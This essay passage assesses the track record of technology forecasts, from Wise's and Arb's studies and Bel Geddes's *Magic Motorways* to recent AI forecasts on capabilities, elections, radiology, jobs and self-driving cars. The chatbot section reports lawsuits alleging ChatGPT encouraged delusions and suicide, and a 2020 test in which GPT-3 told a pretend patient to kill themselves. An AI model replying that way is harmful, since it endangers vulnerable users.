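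The test was lenient about dates because it gave credit for predictions that were still coming true. By 1976, the most recent predictions were 36 years old and the oldest were 86. A merchant or highway department that needed a predicted change to arrive on time would have counted fewer successes.

Forecasters' accuracy was at best weakly related to their general technical knowledge, and unrelated to their knowledge of the particular field. Predictions that things would stay the same did about as well as predictions of change. The British motor trade's forecast of a ceiling of 1 million cars was both expert and cautious, but it was wrong within a few years.

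### How large the gap is for effects

A later count gives some idea of how much harder effects are to predict. Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether long-range forecasts about AI deserved attention. He commissioned Arb Research to study forecasts by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and describes the work in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He chose the three because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate forecasts.

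Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction and none of their fiction. Its contractors marked each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous, and recorded whether it was about what technology would be able to do or how technology would interact with the economy or culture. The table leaves out predictions marked ambiguous and those that looked less than 30 years ahead. Karnofsky gives totals for all predictions and for those about technology's capabilities, so the figures for effects are the difference between the two.

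| Writer | Technology: right | Share | Effects: right | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 | 73% | 12 of 37 | 32% |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 | 51% | 44 of 110 | 40% |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 | 41% | 5 of 26 | 19% |
| Together | 110 of 216 | 51% | 61 of 173 | 35% |

All three writers did worse on effects than on technology. The gap remains when the 69 ambiguous predictions are included. If they all count as right, the shares that came true are 59 percent for technology and 44 percent for effects. If they all count as wrong, the shares are 42 and 31 percent. Clarke made most of the predictions, though, so the totals mainly reflect his record.

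A prediction about a technology's effects can fail because the technology never arrives or because people use it differently than the forecaster expected. If half of all technologies arrive as predicted, and people respond as predicted to 70 percent of those, then 35 percent of predictions about effects come true. That happens to match the table, but it is only an illustration, because many effects follow from technology that already exists. The car already worked by 1925, so forecasters of its effects had an advantage over Asimov, who expected in 1964 that much ground traffic fifty years later would travel a foot or two above the surface.

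Luke Muehlhauser, who studied forecasting at Open Philanthropy, had read old predictions and histories of invention. His impression, given in *Futurism's Track Record*, was that futurists judged fairly well what would be technically possible but showed little ability to predict its long-term social consequences. He did not base this on a count of forecasts, but it agrees with Wise's result and Arb's.

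### Other published hit rates

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organization, published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002) evaluated the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, eight experts graded each item on a five-point scale ("Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops", "What?"). About 45 percent of the items received an average grade of "Okay" or better and were counted as accurate. The highest-graded items included business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were near the bottom.

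Albright found that about 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communication were right. In every other field, including infrastructure and transportation, the results varied widely, and fewer than about half were right. He attributed the difference to trends that were already visible in 1967. Computer parts had been getting steadily better and cheaper, and the trend continued for the next 33 years. Forecasters of car ownership also had a strong trend to extend, but they had to guess when growth would slow, because households need only so many cars.

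Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the items on the list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected about that share to come true. If so, they were far too confident, though a hit rate of 45 percent might be respectable for someone who claimed even odds.

H. G. Wells had a much better record. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* summarizes a 2007 tally in which Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, assessed dozens of predictions from Wells's *Anticipations*. Crabtree judged about 80 percent of them at least partly right and 60 percent "extremely accurate". Wells foresaw that most people would travel in separate road vehicles and that railways would be left with heavy freight.

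The programmer Dan Luu gave well-known futurists much lower grades. He scored the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7 percent, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3 percent and the business speaker Patrick Dixon at 10 percent. He left several others unscored because their predictions were too vague or the predicted dates had not yet arrived.

Estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy vary widely. Admirers credit him with 86 percent, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as essentially correct because they were off by only a year or two. Luu got his 7 percent by checking a Wikipedia list that one of those admirers had cited. Karnofsky summarizes two separate assessments of Kurzweil's predictions from 1999, which fell in between. Predictions about 2009 were right about as often as wrong, but for 2019 the wrong ones outnumbered the right by almost three to one.

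### Why the rates differ so much

Some of the spread comes from the choice of forecaster. Crabtree picked a book that people still read largely because so much of it came true. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, many of whom became famous for bold claims. Every one he could grade had a poor record. He then added people he remembered as accurate, such as Bill Gates and the software engineer Steve Yegge, and warned that this could bias the comparison. He concluded that deep knowledge of a subject helps, which seems to contradict Wise. But because he chose his knowledgeable forecasters for their accuracy, his sample cannot show how many equally knowledgeable people were wrong.

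How a judge scores partly correct forecasts matters at least as much. Wells expected the New York area to reach 40 million people, but it had 19 million when Crabtree wrote. Wells gets credit only if the judge is scoring whether the city grew enormously, rather than the number. Crabtree's two figures, 80 and 60 percent, differ only in how much error he allowed.

When a forecast is vague, whoever scores it has to decide what the forecaster meant. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (Muehlhauser, 2019) quotes a 1964 forecast that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". No one can say which machines would have met that description. Even a forecast with numbers can be ambiguous. The paper's examples of adequately precise forecasts include one from 1977 that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. New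 cars sold in 2000 averaged about 28.5 in official tests, but all the cars on the road averaged about 22.

Judges disagree about whether a prediction came true even when they share a rule. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used a language model to rescore predictions from a newspaper article by Asimov, with nearly the same instructions as Arb's contractors. Ten of the predictions it scored matched ones that Arb had found, and it gave seven of those the same score as Arb. Its scores were generally harsher. Ten predictions are too few to measure disagreement precisely, but they suggest that a hit rate could change by several percentage points if someone else scored the predictions.

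Deadlines lower the rate further, because an event that arrives late counts as a miss. They lower it more for someone like Kurzweil, who attaches dates, than they would have for most of Wise's forecasters. The evidence conflicts on whether long-range forecasts do worse than short-range ones. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) cites a study by Fye and colleagues in which 38 to 39 percent of technology forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years and only 14 percent at longer ones. A follow-up funded by Open Philanthropy, Bryce Space and Technology's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, found no difference in accuracy between horizons of ten years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20. Forecasters in that study set their dates too early about as often as too late.

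A hit rate also means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100 percent, and explained that Caplan mostly takes the safe side of other people's bad bets. Asimov got five of six right among his hardest dated predictions about technology, which is more impressive than getting many safe ones right, though six is a tiny sample. Ideally, we could compare forecasters with ordinary educated people who were asked the same questions at the time, but such comparisons almost never exist for old forecasts.

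Finally, hit rates leave out whatever the forecaster failed to mention, so a forecaster could score 100 percent and miss most of what mattered. It apparently never occurred to Wells that women might take paid jobs in numbers close to men's, but he made no prediction about it, so the omission doesn't lower his hit rate. The same goes for everyone who wrote about cars and overlooked the hours that mothers would spend driving.

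### Scoring *Magic Motorways*

Bel Geddes ended *Magic Motorways* with a chapter on what a national motorway system would do to American life. The chapter is short enough to score in full, and thirteen of its claims are definite enough to check. Other passages are too vague, such as the hope that travel would restore people's minds and unite the country. In others he says only that something "may" happen, such as new metal industries growing up near mountain power stations. An earlier chapter has two more checkable claims, that the population would rise by another 15 million by 1960 and that motor traffic would double in twenty years. He reported both as other people's estimates, but his argument for new roads relied on them.

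In the table, a claim passes on size if the actual change was between half and twice the predicted change. It passes on timing if a change of the predicted size happened within five years of the stated date. A dash means the test does not apply.

| Claim | Existence | Direction | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People drive more and buy more cars and related goods | yes | yes | – | – |
| A city's commuting radius grows sixfold | yes | yes | no | – |
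| New roads open land for new communities | yes | yes | – | – |
| Cities become centres for work, the country for living | yes | no | – | – |
| Business becomes more stable | yes | yes | – | – |
| Fast trucks carry perishable food to cities overnight | yes | yes | – | – |
| Farmers give up crops that distant farms grow better | yes | yes | – | – |
| Tourists' range trebles | yes | yes | no | – |
| New suburbs keep through traffic off residential streets | yes | yes | – | – |
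| New suburbs have pedestrian underpasses and houses placed for sun and wind | no | – | – | – |
| Factory workers live in the country, 30 to 50 miles from the mill | yes | yes | no | – |
| Farms centre on shared terminals run by farmers | no | – | – | – |
| The army can move most of its force across the country in a day or two | yes | yes | no | – |
| Population rises by 15 million by 1960 | yes | yes | no | no |
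| Traffic doubles by 1960 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The traffic forecast is the only one to pass all four tests. Americans drove about 302 billion vehicle-miles in 1940 and 719 billion in 1960, or 2.4 times as many, and the total had doubled by 1955. The population grew by 47 million, from 132 million to 179 million. That was three times the forecast increase of 15 million, which had already been reached by about 1949. Bel Geddes's figures therefore missed two-thirds of the growth, although the total they implied for 1960, about 147 million, was only 18 percent too low.

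His other numbers were mostly too ambitious. He put average traffic speed at 20 miles an hour, so travelling six times as far in 45 minutes would require an average of 120, faster than the speed he gave for his fastest lane. A truck crossing 3,000 miles at 60 miles an hour needs 50 hours without a stop, and moving an army would take many trucks.

Several of the other scores are debatable. Homes did move out of the cities, but many jobs moved out too, and the central cities' share of metropolitan jobs fell, so the claim about work and living got the direction wrong. A judge could reasonably object that central cities still gained jobs faster than residents. Business was steadier after 1945 than between the wars, but government policy and safer banks contributed far more to this than trucks did. Some of the correct forecasts were also easy to make. Federal housing officials had been recommending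 residential streets without through traffic since the 1930s.

The total depends mostly on the rule.

| Rule | Score | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| The effect happened, in the predicted direction | 12 of 15 | 80% |
| As above, but half a point if a stated size or date was wrong | 9.5 of 15 | 63% |
| The claim passes every test that applies to it | 7 of 15 | 47% |
| As above, counting only claims that give a size | 1 of 6 | 17% |

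The same facts can therefore give one chapter either Crabtree's success rate for Wells or one close to Albright's for Kahn and Wiener. Bel Geddes also benefited from leaving out numbers. Six of his claims pass under the third rule without giving a size or a date, and all six might have failed if he had been more specific.

It is also debatable whether the claims about commuting, tourists and the army should count, because they depended on 100-mile-an-hour lanes that nobody built. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Don't Blame the Future* quotes a 1939 *Business Week* report that the Bureau of Public Roads was inclined to "pooh-pooh" the whole plan. In 1997 engineers used magnets in the road to guide specially equipped cars along 7.6 miles of Interstate 15 near San Diego, but by 2006 no automated highway was in daily use. Without those three claims, the strict score would rise to 7 of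 12, or 58 percent.

Adding the previous chapter would probably lower the score. In it, Bel Geddes wrote that if transport kept advancing, the average person of 1960 would fly about in a small aircraft. He also expected air conditioning to be as common as heating, but only about one American home in eight had it in 1960. He was wrong that clothes would become too cheap to be worth washing, though right that artificial fibres would become a major industry. Unlike the forecasters whom Wise and Arb studied, he did no better on technology than on effects. One reason may be that his predictions about technology were more specific, and so easier to prove wrong.

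### What a list of fifteen can prove

Suppose a judge decides that two of the failed sizes were only illustrations: the sixfold radius, which comes from a picture caption, and the 30 to 50 miles, which Bel Geddes said only was possible. The strict score is then 9 of 15, or 60 percent. If these 15 claims were a random sample of all the claims that he might have made, the range of underlying hit rates consistent with that score would be roughly

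(h + z²/2n ± z√(h(1 − h)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where h is the hit rate in the sample, n is the number of claims, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With h = 0.6 and n = 15, the interval runs from about 36 to 80 percent. The score cannot distinguish a forecaster who is usually wrong from one who is right four times out of five. With 90 hits in 150, the interval would narrow to between 52 and 67 percent.

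Even the wide interval is too narrow, because the claims are not independent. The new communities, the commuting radius and the factory workers' homes all depended on people moving out of cities. If Americans had stayed in cities, all three claims would have failed. The larger studies have the same problem, since Clarke's hundreds of predictions include many about rockets. A longer list of predictions also doesn't correct a scoring rule that is too generous or a judge who misread the question.

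### Famous forecasts, some of which nobody made

Most arguments about forecasting rely on a few chosen examples rather than lists of predictions. According to Open Philanthropy's report, people who think long-range forecasting is possible cite a few predictions that look prescient, and people who think it is impossible cite a few that failed badly. This is selection bias, and it can hide how often a forecaster was right. If a forecaster makes 200 predictions and gets 80 right, an admirer can accurately quote ten hits and a critic ten misses, but neither set of examples shows that the hit rate was 40 percent.

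Invented predictions make the sample even worse. Probably the most famous failed forecast about transport is the one *The Times* of London supposedly published in 1894, which said that every street in the city would be under nine feet of horse manure within fifty years. Writers usually tell the story to show that experts extrapolate blindly and that technology rescues everyone. The historian Stephen Davies's 2004 essay "The Great Horse-Manure Crisis of 1894" made the story popular but gave no reference for it. In 2018 *The Times* reported that it could find no such article in its archive. London did have a serious manure problem, but that isn't evidence that anyone made the forecast.

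Other favourites have weak sources. In 1903 a Michigan banker supposedly told Henry Ford's lawyer, Horace Rackham, not to invest in Ford's company because the horse was here to stay and the car was a fad. The story appears in Sarah Bushnell's admiring 1922 biography of Ford, published after the investment had made Rackham rich. The banker may well have given the advice, but the wording could have changed in the nearly twenty years before the book appeared. Gottlieb Daimler, the German car pioneer, often gets credit for predicting that the world would never need more than a million cars because there would not be enough chauffeurs. Many versions date the remark to 1901, but Daimler died in 1900.

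Genuine failures are easy to find. In October 1899 the American magazine *The Literary Digest* wrote that cars would probably get cheaper but would never be as common as bicycles. Two months earlier, the newspaper article that promised quiet asphalt streets had predicted that every man would one day have a car. A writer can therefore quote a forecast from 1899 to show either that people foresaw the mass-market car or that they did not. To learn which view was more common, someone would have to count the forecasts that no one has had a reason to quote since.

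## How forecasts of AI's social effects have fared so far

Wise found that Americans had predicted technical change better than its effects on society. Enough AI forecasts have now reached their target dates to start checking whether they show the same pattern. Predictions of what AI would be able to do and how much people would use it are fairly easy to check against test scores and company revenues. Predictions about elections, jobs or mental health are harder to check, because they seldom come with numbers and AI is never the only influence.

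### What AI can do and how much people use it

Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The general public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18.

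| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | Hundreds of important open problems solved by October 2026 |
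| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The length of a software task is the time a skilled person would need to do it. The 2054 estimate comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, which gave the Millennium Prize problems as an example. These are famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Even a year later, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that experts gave only a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or help substantially, by 2040.

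Todd blames his errors partly on a change in trend. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last, so he often chose a figure between the old rate and the new one. State highway departments made a similar mistake when they waited to see whether a change in traffic growth would persist. Todd also misread test scores. A rise from 2 to 4 percent represents about as much progress as one from 10 to 20, but is easy to mistake for a gain of only two points.

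The misses in the table are less independent than they look, because one general speed-up raised all the scores at once, but an earlier set of forecasts shows the same error. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, asked 169 experts and superforecasters about AI, climate, weapons and disease. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. The same people expected too much of clean hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not cautious about technology in general. Individually, they also did no better than a simple rule that extended the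 current trend.

The institute's 2026 results show the same pattern. Between April 20 and May 11, it asked its panel to forecast the length of the longest software task AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, the testing group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Since the previous summer, the panel had also raised its estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040, superforecasters by more than experts. Nobody can yet score that estimate or the experts' median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical job.

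Forecasters who already expected rapid progress made smaller errors, sometimes predicting too much progress and sometimes too little. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than workers by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a mathematics test, at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. Their forecasts were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test and 7 points too high on a programming test. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted even faster progress. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the same team, estimates that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario described.

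AI forecasts that came true late or not at all are also easy to find. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks four of its five settled predictions as misses, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site collects the most publicized predictions, so its 20 percent success rate doesn't show how accurate forecasters are in general. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own one-year forecasts, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018.

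Even the enthusiasts underestimated how much customers would pay. Epoch AI's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined yearly revenue rate of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual rate was $30.4 billion. Revenue is only a rough measure of use, since many people use free versions. Growth may still fall short of the boldest forecasts. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he now thinks may be too high.

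On the same survey's only question about a social effect, respondents guessed too high rather than too low. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6 percent did. Some respondents had expected job losses to alarm the public. But Todd and most other forecasters had predicted no large effects on national income or employment by now, and in October 2026 Todd reported that none had appeared.

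### AI fakes and the 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum's *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* ranked false information as the most severe risk of the next two years and described AI as amplifying it. Nearly three billion people were due to vote in that period. The forum's report warned that false information "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies" and cause civil unrest. Many people feared that AI fakes would decide an election, though the report did not predict this.

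In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 uses of AI that *Wired* had recorded in that year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, one candidate who had lost his voice openly used a synthetic copy of it to talk to voters. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. In a count they cite of false claims about the American election, ordinary editing and misleading captions were seven times as common as AI.

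Even when fakes cost little to make, they need an audience that is ready to believe them, and AI does not supply one. Simon and Altay (2025) add in *Don't Panic Yet* that voters are hard to persuade by any method. They describe an experiment in which 1.7 million persuadable voters each saw an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with very little effect. Kapoor, Narayanan, Simon and Altay had all predicted before the elections that fears of AI misinformation were exaggerated, so they were partly judging their own forecasts. But a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, quoted in Tech Brew's *What happened to the AI election* (2024), also found no evidence that AI had measurably changed any result, although people had used it maliciously in most major elections.

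AI's effect on the 2024 US presidential election could have been too small to measure and still have mattered. Donald Trump won Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by a combined margin of about 230,000 votes, so he would have lost the presidency if about 115,000 of his voters there, or 0.7 percent of those who voted in the three states, had switched to Kamala Harris. Nobody has a method that could rule out an influence of that size. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* argues that there is too little data to declare the threat imaginary, but agrees that the worst predictions failed.

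The forum's actual wording proved somewhat more accurate than the popular version. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies reported a covert campaign on TikTok. The annulment was a radical disruption, but the reports mostly described coordinated accounts and undeclared payments to influencers. It also affected only one country, whereas the forum had warned of disruption in several.

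Since then AI content has become more common in politics. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) classed 5.9 percent of election images on three platforms as deepfakes, meaning images made or altered with AI. Most were harmless, and the harmful ones drew 0.1 percent of views on X. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) studied the websites, emails and posts of 12,977 American candidates and found that detectable AI content, usually unlabeled, rose significantly between 2023 and 2025. It also cites an estimate of nearly $80 million spent on broadcasting AI advertisements in the 2026 election cycle.

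State laws seem to have made little difference. Most only require campaigns to disclose their use of AI, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), and Gueorguieva and colleagues found at most a modest reduction in states with such laws. The Munich Security Conference judged the effect in 2024 negligible but expects greater disruption later. If that happens, the forum will have predicted the effect too early. No one has yet had time to study whether AI changed any result in the American midterms of November 2026.

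### Hinton on radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. His advice depended on this forecast about technology and on a second, unstated forecast that hospitals would then need fewer radiologists.

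The forecast about technology came partly true, and early. *The algorithm will see you now* (Deena Mousa, 2025) describes a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But such models often did worse at hospitals that had not supplied their training images, and each handled only a few of the conditions a radiologist looks for.

The unstated forecast was wrong. Mousa reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and that the average radiologist earned $520,000, about 48 percent more than in 2015. Hinton told *The New York Times* that May that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

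Demand for radiologists has continued partly because reading scans takes up only some of their time. Mousa cites a study that put the share at 36 percent, with the rest going to tasks such as advising other doctors and supervising examinations. If AI halved the reading time, a department could do the same work with 18 percent fewer hours. That saving would disappear if doctors responded to faster results by ordering enough extra scans to raise the total workload by 22 percent.

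AI Forecast Ledger marks Hinton's prediction as missed as of 2021, and the deadline for the ten-year version has now passed too. Fortunately, few hospitals acted on the prediction. American radiologists train for at least five years after medical school, so closing the training programmes in 2016 would have cut off the supply of new radiologists from about 2021, just as demand was rising.

### Frey and Osborne's 47 percent

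*The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford, contains the best-known estimate of how many jobs computers could automate. Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether computers could do all the tasks in each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model on those judgements, using official ratings of how much each job required dexterity, originality, persuasion and similar abilities. The model gave each of the 702 occupations in their data a probability of automation. Occupations with a probability above 70 percent employed 47 percent of American workers.

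Newspapers often reported that robots would take 47 percent of jobs. Frey and Osborne had forecast only that technology could automate these jobs, "perhaps" within a decade or two. They wrote that they were not estimating how many jobs would actually be automated. That number would also depend on wages, laws and customers' preferences.

As a forecast about employment, it has failed so far. American employers had about 136 million people on their payrolls in 2013 and about 158 million in 2025, and unemployment stayed below 5 percent throughout 2025. The model gave accountants and auditors a 94 percent probability of automation, but their number grew from about 1.3 million to about 1.6 million between 2012 and 2024.

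Comparing high-risk occupations with the rest tests the ranking better than total employment does, because gains in some jobs can offset losses in others. In *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez (2021) used a similar measure of risk for 21 rich countries. Between 2012 and 2019, employment grew by 6 percent in high-risk occupations and 18 percent in low-risk ones. That fits the direction of the forecast, although trade and an ageing population also affected which jobs grew.

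Frey and Osborne's ranking looks worse for the years since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. They had treated originality as an obstacle to automation and gave writers and software developers only about a 4 percent probability of being automated. Language models now do the tasks of these jobs better than those of most others. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs.

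Whether AI caused that fall is in dispute. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back as interest rates rose, which would also hurt young programmers first. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations had not changed unusually fast since ChatGPT's release. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median expert expects inexperienced workers to remain a small share of new hires at the largest technology companies, and that some panellists name AI as a cause. Frey and Osborne's two decades run until 2033, so it is too early to make a final judgment of their forecast's size or timing.

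### Self-driving cars

Daniel Fagnant and Kara Kockelman estimated in *Preparing a Nation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2013) that if self-driving cars made up 10 percent of vehicles in the United States, they would save about 1,100 lives a year and increase total driving by 2 percent. At 90 percent, they would save 21,700 lives a year and increase driving by 9 percent. James Anderson and colleagues at the RAND Corporation wrote in 2014 that people who could work or sleep while traveling might live farther out, which would spread cities further.

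These forecasts described what would happen if the technology were adopted, while the forecasts that failed were mostly about adoption itself. In April 2019 Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. Waymo, the largest American operator, was giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

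Waymo's cars do appear to be safer. By the company's own analysis, they were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Most of that driving was in a few cities, and there hasn't been enough of it to show how many deaths the cars prevent. At the national rate of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, only three or four deaths would be expected with human drivers over that distance, too few for a reliable comparison.

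The forecasts for the whole country remain untested. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, and all the miles in Waymo's analysis come to less than a hundredth of 1 percent of that. Even if every driverless mile were travel that wouldn't otherwise have happened, the increase would be too small to detect in the national figures.

The best early evidence on driving comes from an experiment by Mustapha Harb and colleagues (2018), who imitated self-driving cars by giving 13 people in the San Francisco area a free chauffeur for a week. The participants' cars travelled 83 percent farther, partly because people sent them on errands without riding along. The increase supports the direction of Fagnant and Kockelman's forecast, but people may take unusual trips when they have a free chauffeur for only a week, and 13 people is a very small sample.

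The prediction about sprawl depends on people owning self-driving cars, which few can yet buy. A taxi that operates only within a city doesn't help anyone move 50 miles away. Long commutes would also need freeways, and California barred Waymo from them on November 11, 2026, after several of its cars drove into a construction closure. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

### Chatbots, delusions and suicide

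Eight American states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida did so in June. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and in some cases assisted or failed to discourage suicide, Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

At least two people had predicted something like this. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalled being surprised that short exposure to it "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He meant mainly that they believed the program understood them, a much milder delusion than those in the lawsuits.

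The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard came much closer in an August 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. He suggested that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis, because using one feels so much like talking to a person even though the user knows it is not. He described several delusions that might result, such as a belief that a foreign intelligence agency was spying through the chatbot. He did not estimate how many people would be affected or when. Within two years, relatives and journalists were reporting such cases.

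The risk of chatbots giving dangerous replies about suicide was visible even earlier. In 2020 the French company Nabla tested GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, as a medical assistant. When a pretend patient asked whether to commit suicide, the model answered, "I think you should."

Individual cases cannot establish how often chatbots cause harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 percent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. With about 800 million users, that is about 560,000 people a week, but psychosis is common enough that many of them would have been ill anyway. A transcript can show that a chatbot encouraged a delusion, but not what would have happened without the chatbot. To find that out, researchers would have to compare heavy chatbot users with similar people who are not heavy users, and allow for the likelihood that people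 in distress use chatbots more. The courts have not yet decided the states' claims.

### Falling computer science enrolment

Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12 percent in autumn 2026. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) reports the figures from the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects records from most of the country's colleges. Over two years, enrolment fell 18 percent in undergraduate programmes and 27 percent in graduate programmes. The undergraduate figures imply a fall of about 7 percent in the first year.

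Predictions about programming itself were common. In *The End of Programming* (2023), the computer scientist Matt Welsh argued that people would soon train AI systems instead of writing most software, and that computer science courses would have to change. Forecasts of how many students would stop applying to those courses are much harder to find. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gave little reason to expect such a drop, since it projected that the number of software developers and testers would grow by 17 percent between 2023 and 2033.

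AI is a plausible cause of the fall, but so is the hiring slump in technology, and the enrolment figures don't separate their effects. Computer science has also lost students before for reasons other than AI. After the dot-com crash, the number of students newly choosing it as their main subject at American research universities halved between 2000 and 2007, according to the Computing Research Association. Tighter visa rules may have kept away foreign students, on whom graduate programmes depend heavily. Some students may have moved to new degrees in AI or data science, which are counted under other subjects.

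If AI has reduced enrolment, it may have done so partly through the forecasts. A student choosing a degree at 18 has to guess what the job market will look like four years later, and one who has read that AI will replace programmers may choose nursing while companies are still hiring programmers. Enrolment could then fall even if the forecasts about jobs turn out to be wrong.

### Scoring the cases

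The table applies the same four tests as the one for *Magic Motorways*. Most dashes mean that the forecaster gave no number or date. The table omits the fall in computer science enrolment because nobody forecast it, so it can't count as a hit or a miss.

| Forecast | Existence | Direction | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI fakes decide elections in 2024 | no evidence | – | – | – |
| False information disrupts elections in several countries by January 2026 | yes | yes | no | yes |
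| AI reads scans better than radiologists by 2021, or 2026 at the latest | on some tasks | yes | – | on some tasks |
| Hospitals stop needing new radiologists | no | – | – | – |
| Jobs at high risk of automation do worse than others | yes, cause uncertain | yes | – | – |
| Computers take 47 percent of jobs by 2033 (popular reading) | too early | too early | too early | too early |
| Self-driving cars have fewer injury crashes | yes | yes | – | – |
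| Self-driving cars cut national road deaths | too early | too early | too early | – |
| Self-driving cars increase total driving and sprawl | too early | too early | too early | – |
| Chatbots feed delusions in vulnerable people | reported, cause unproven | – | – | – |

Several of these scores are debatable. The second row passes on existence and timing only because of Romania, and a judge who required AI to have played a large part would fail it. The score for self-driving cars' safety relies on information from the company that makes them. A hit rate calculated from the table would also be misleading, because these forecasts became famous, or look interesting now, for reasons connected with how they turned out.

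## How far the record on cars carries over to AI

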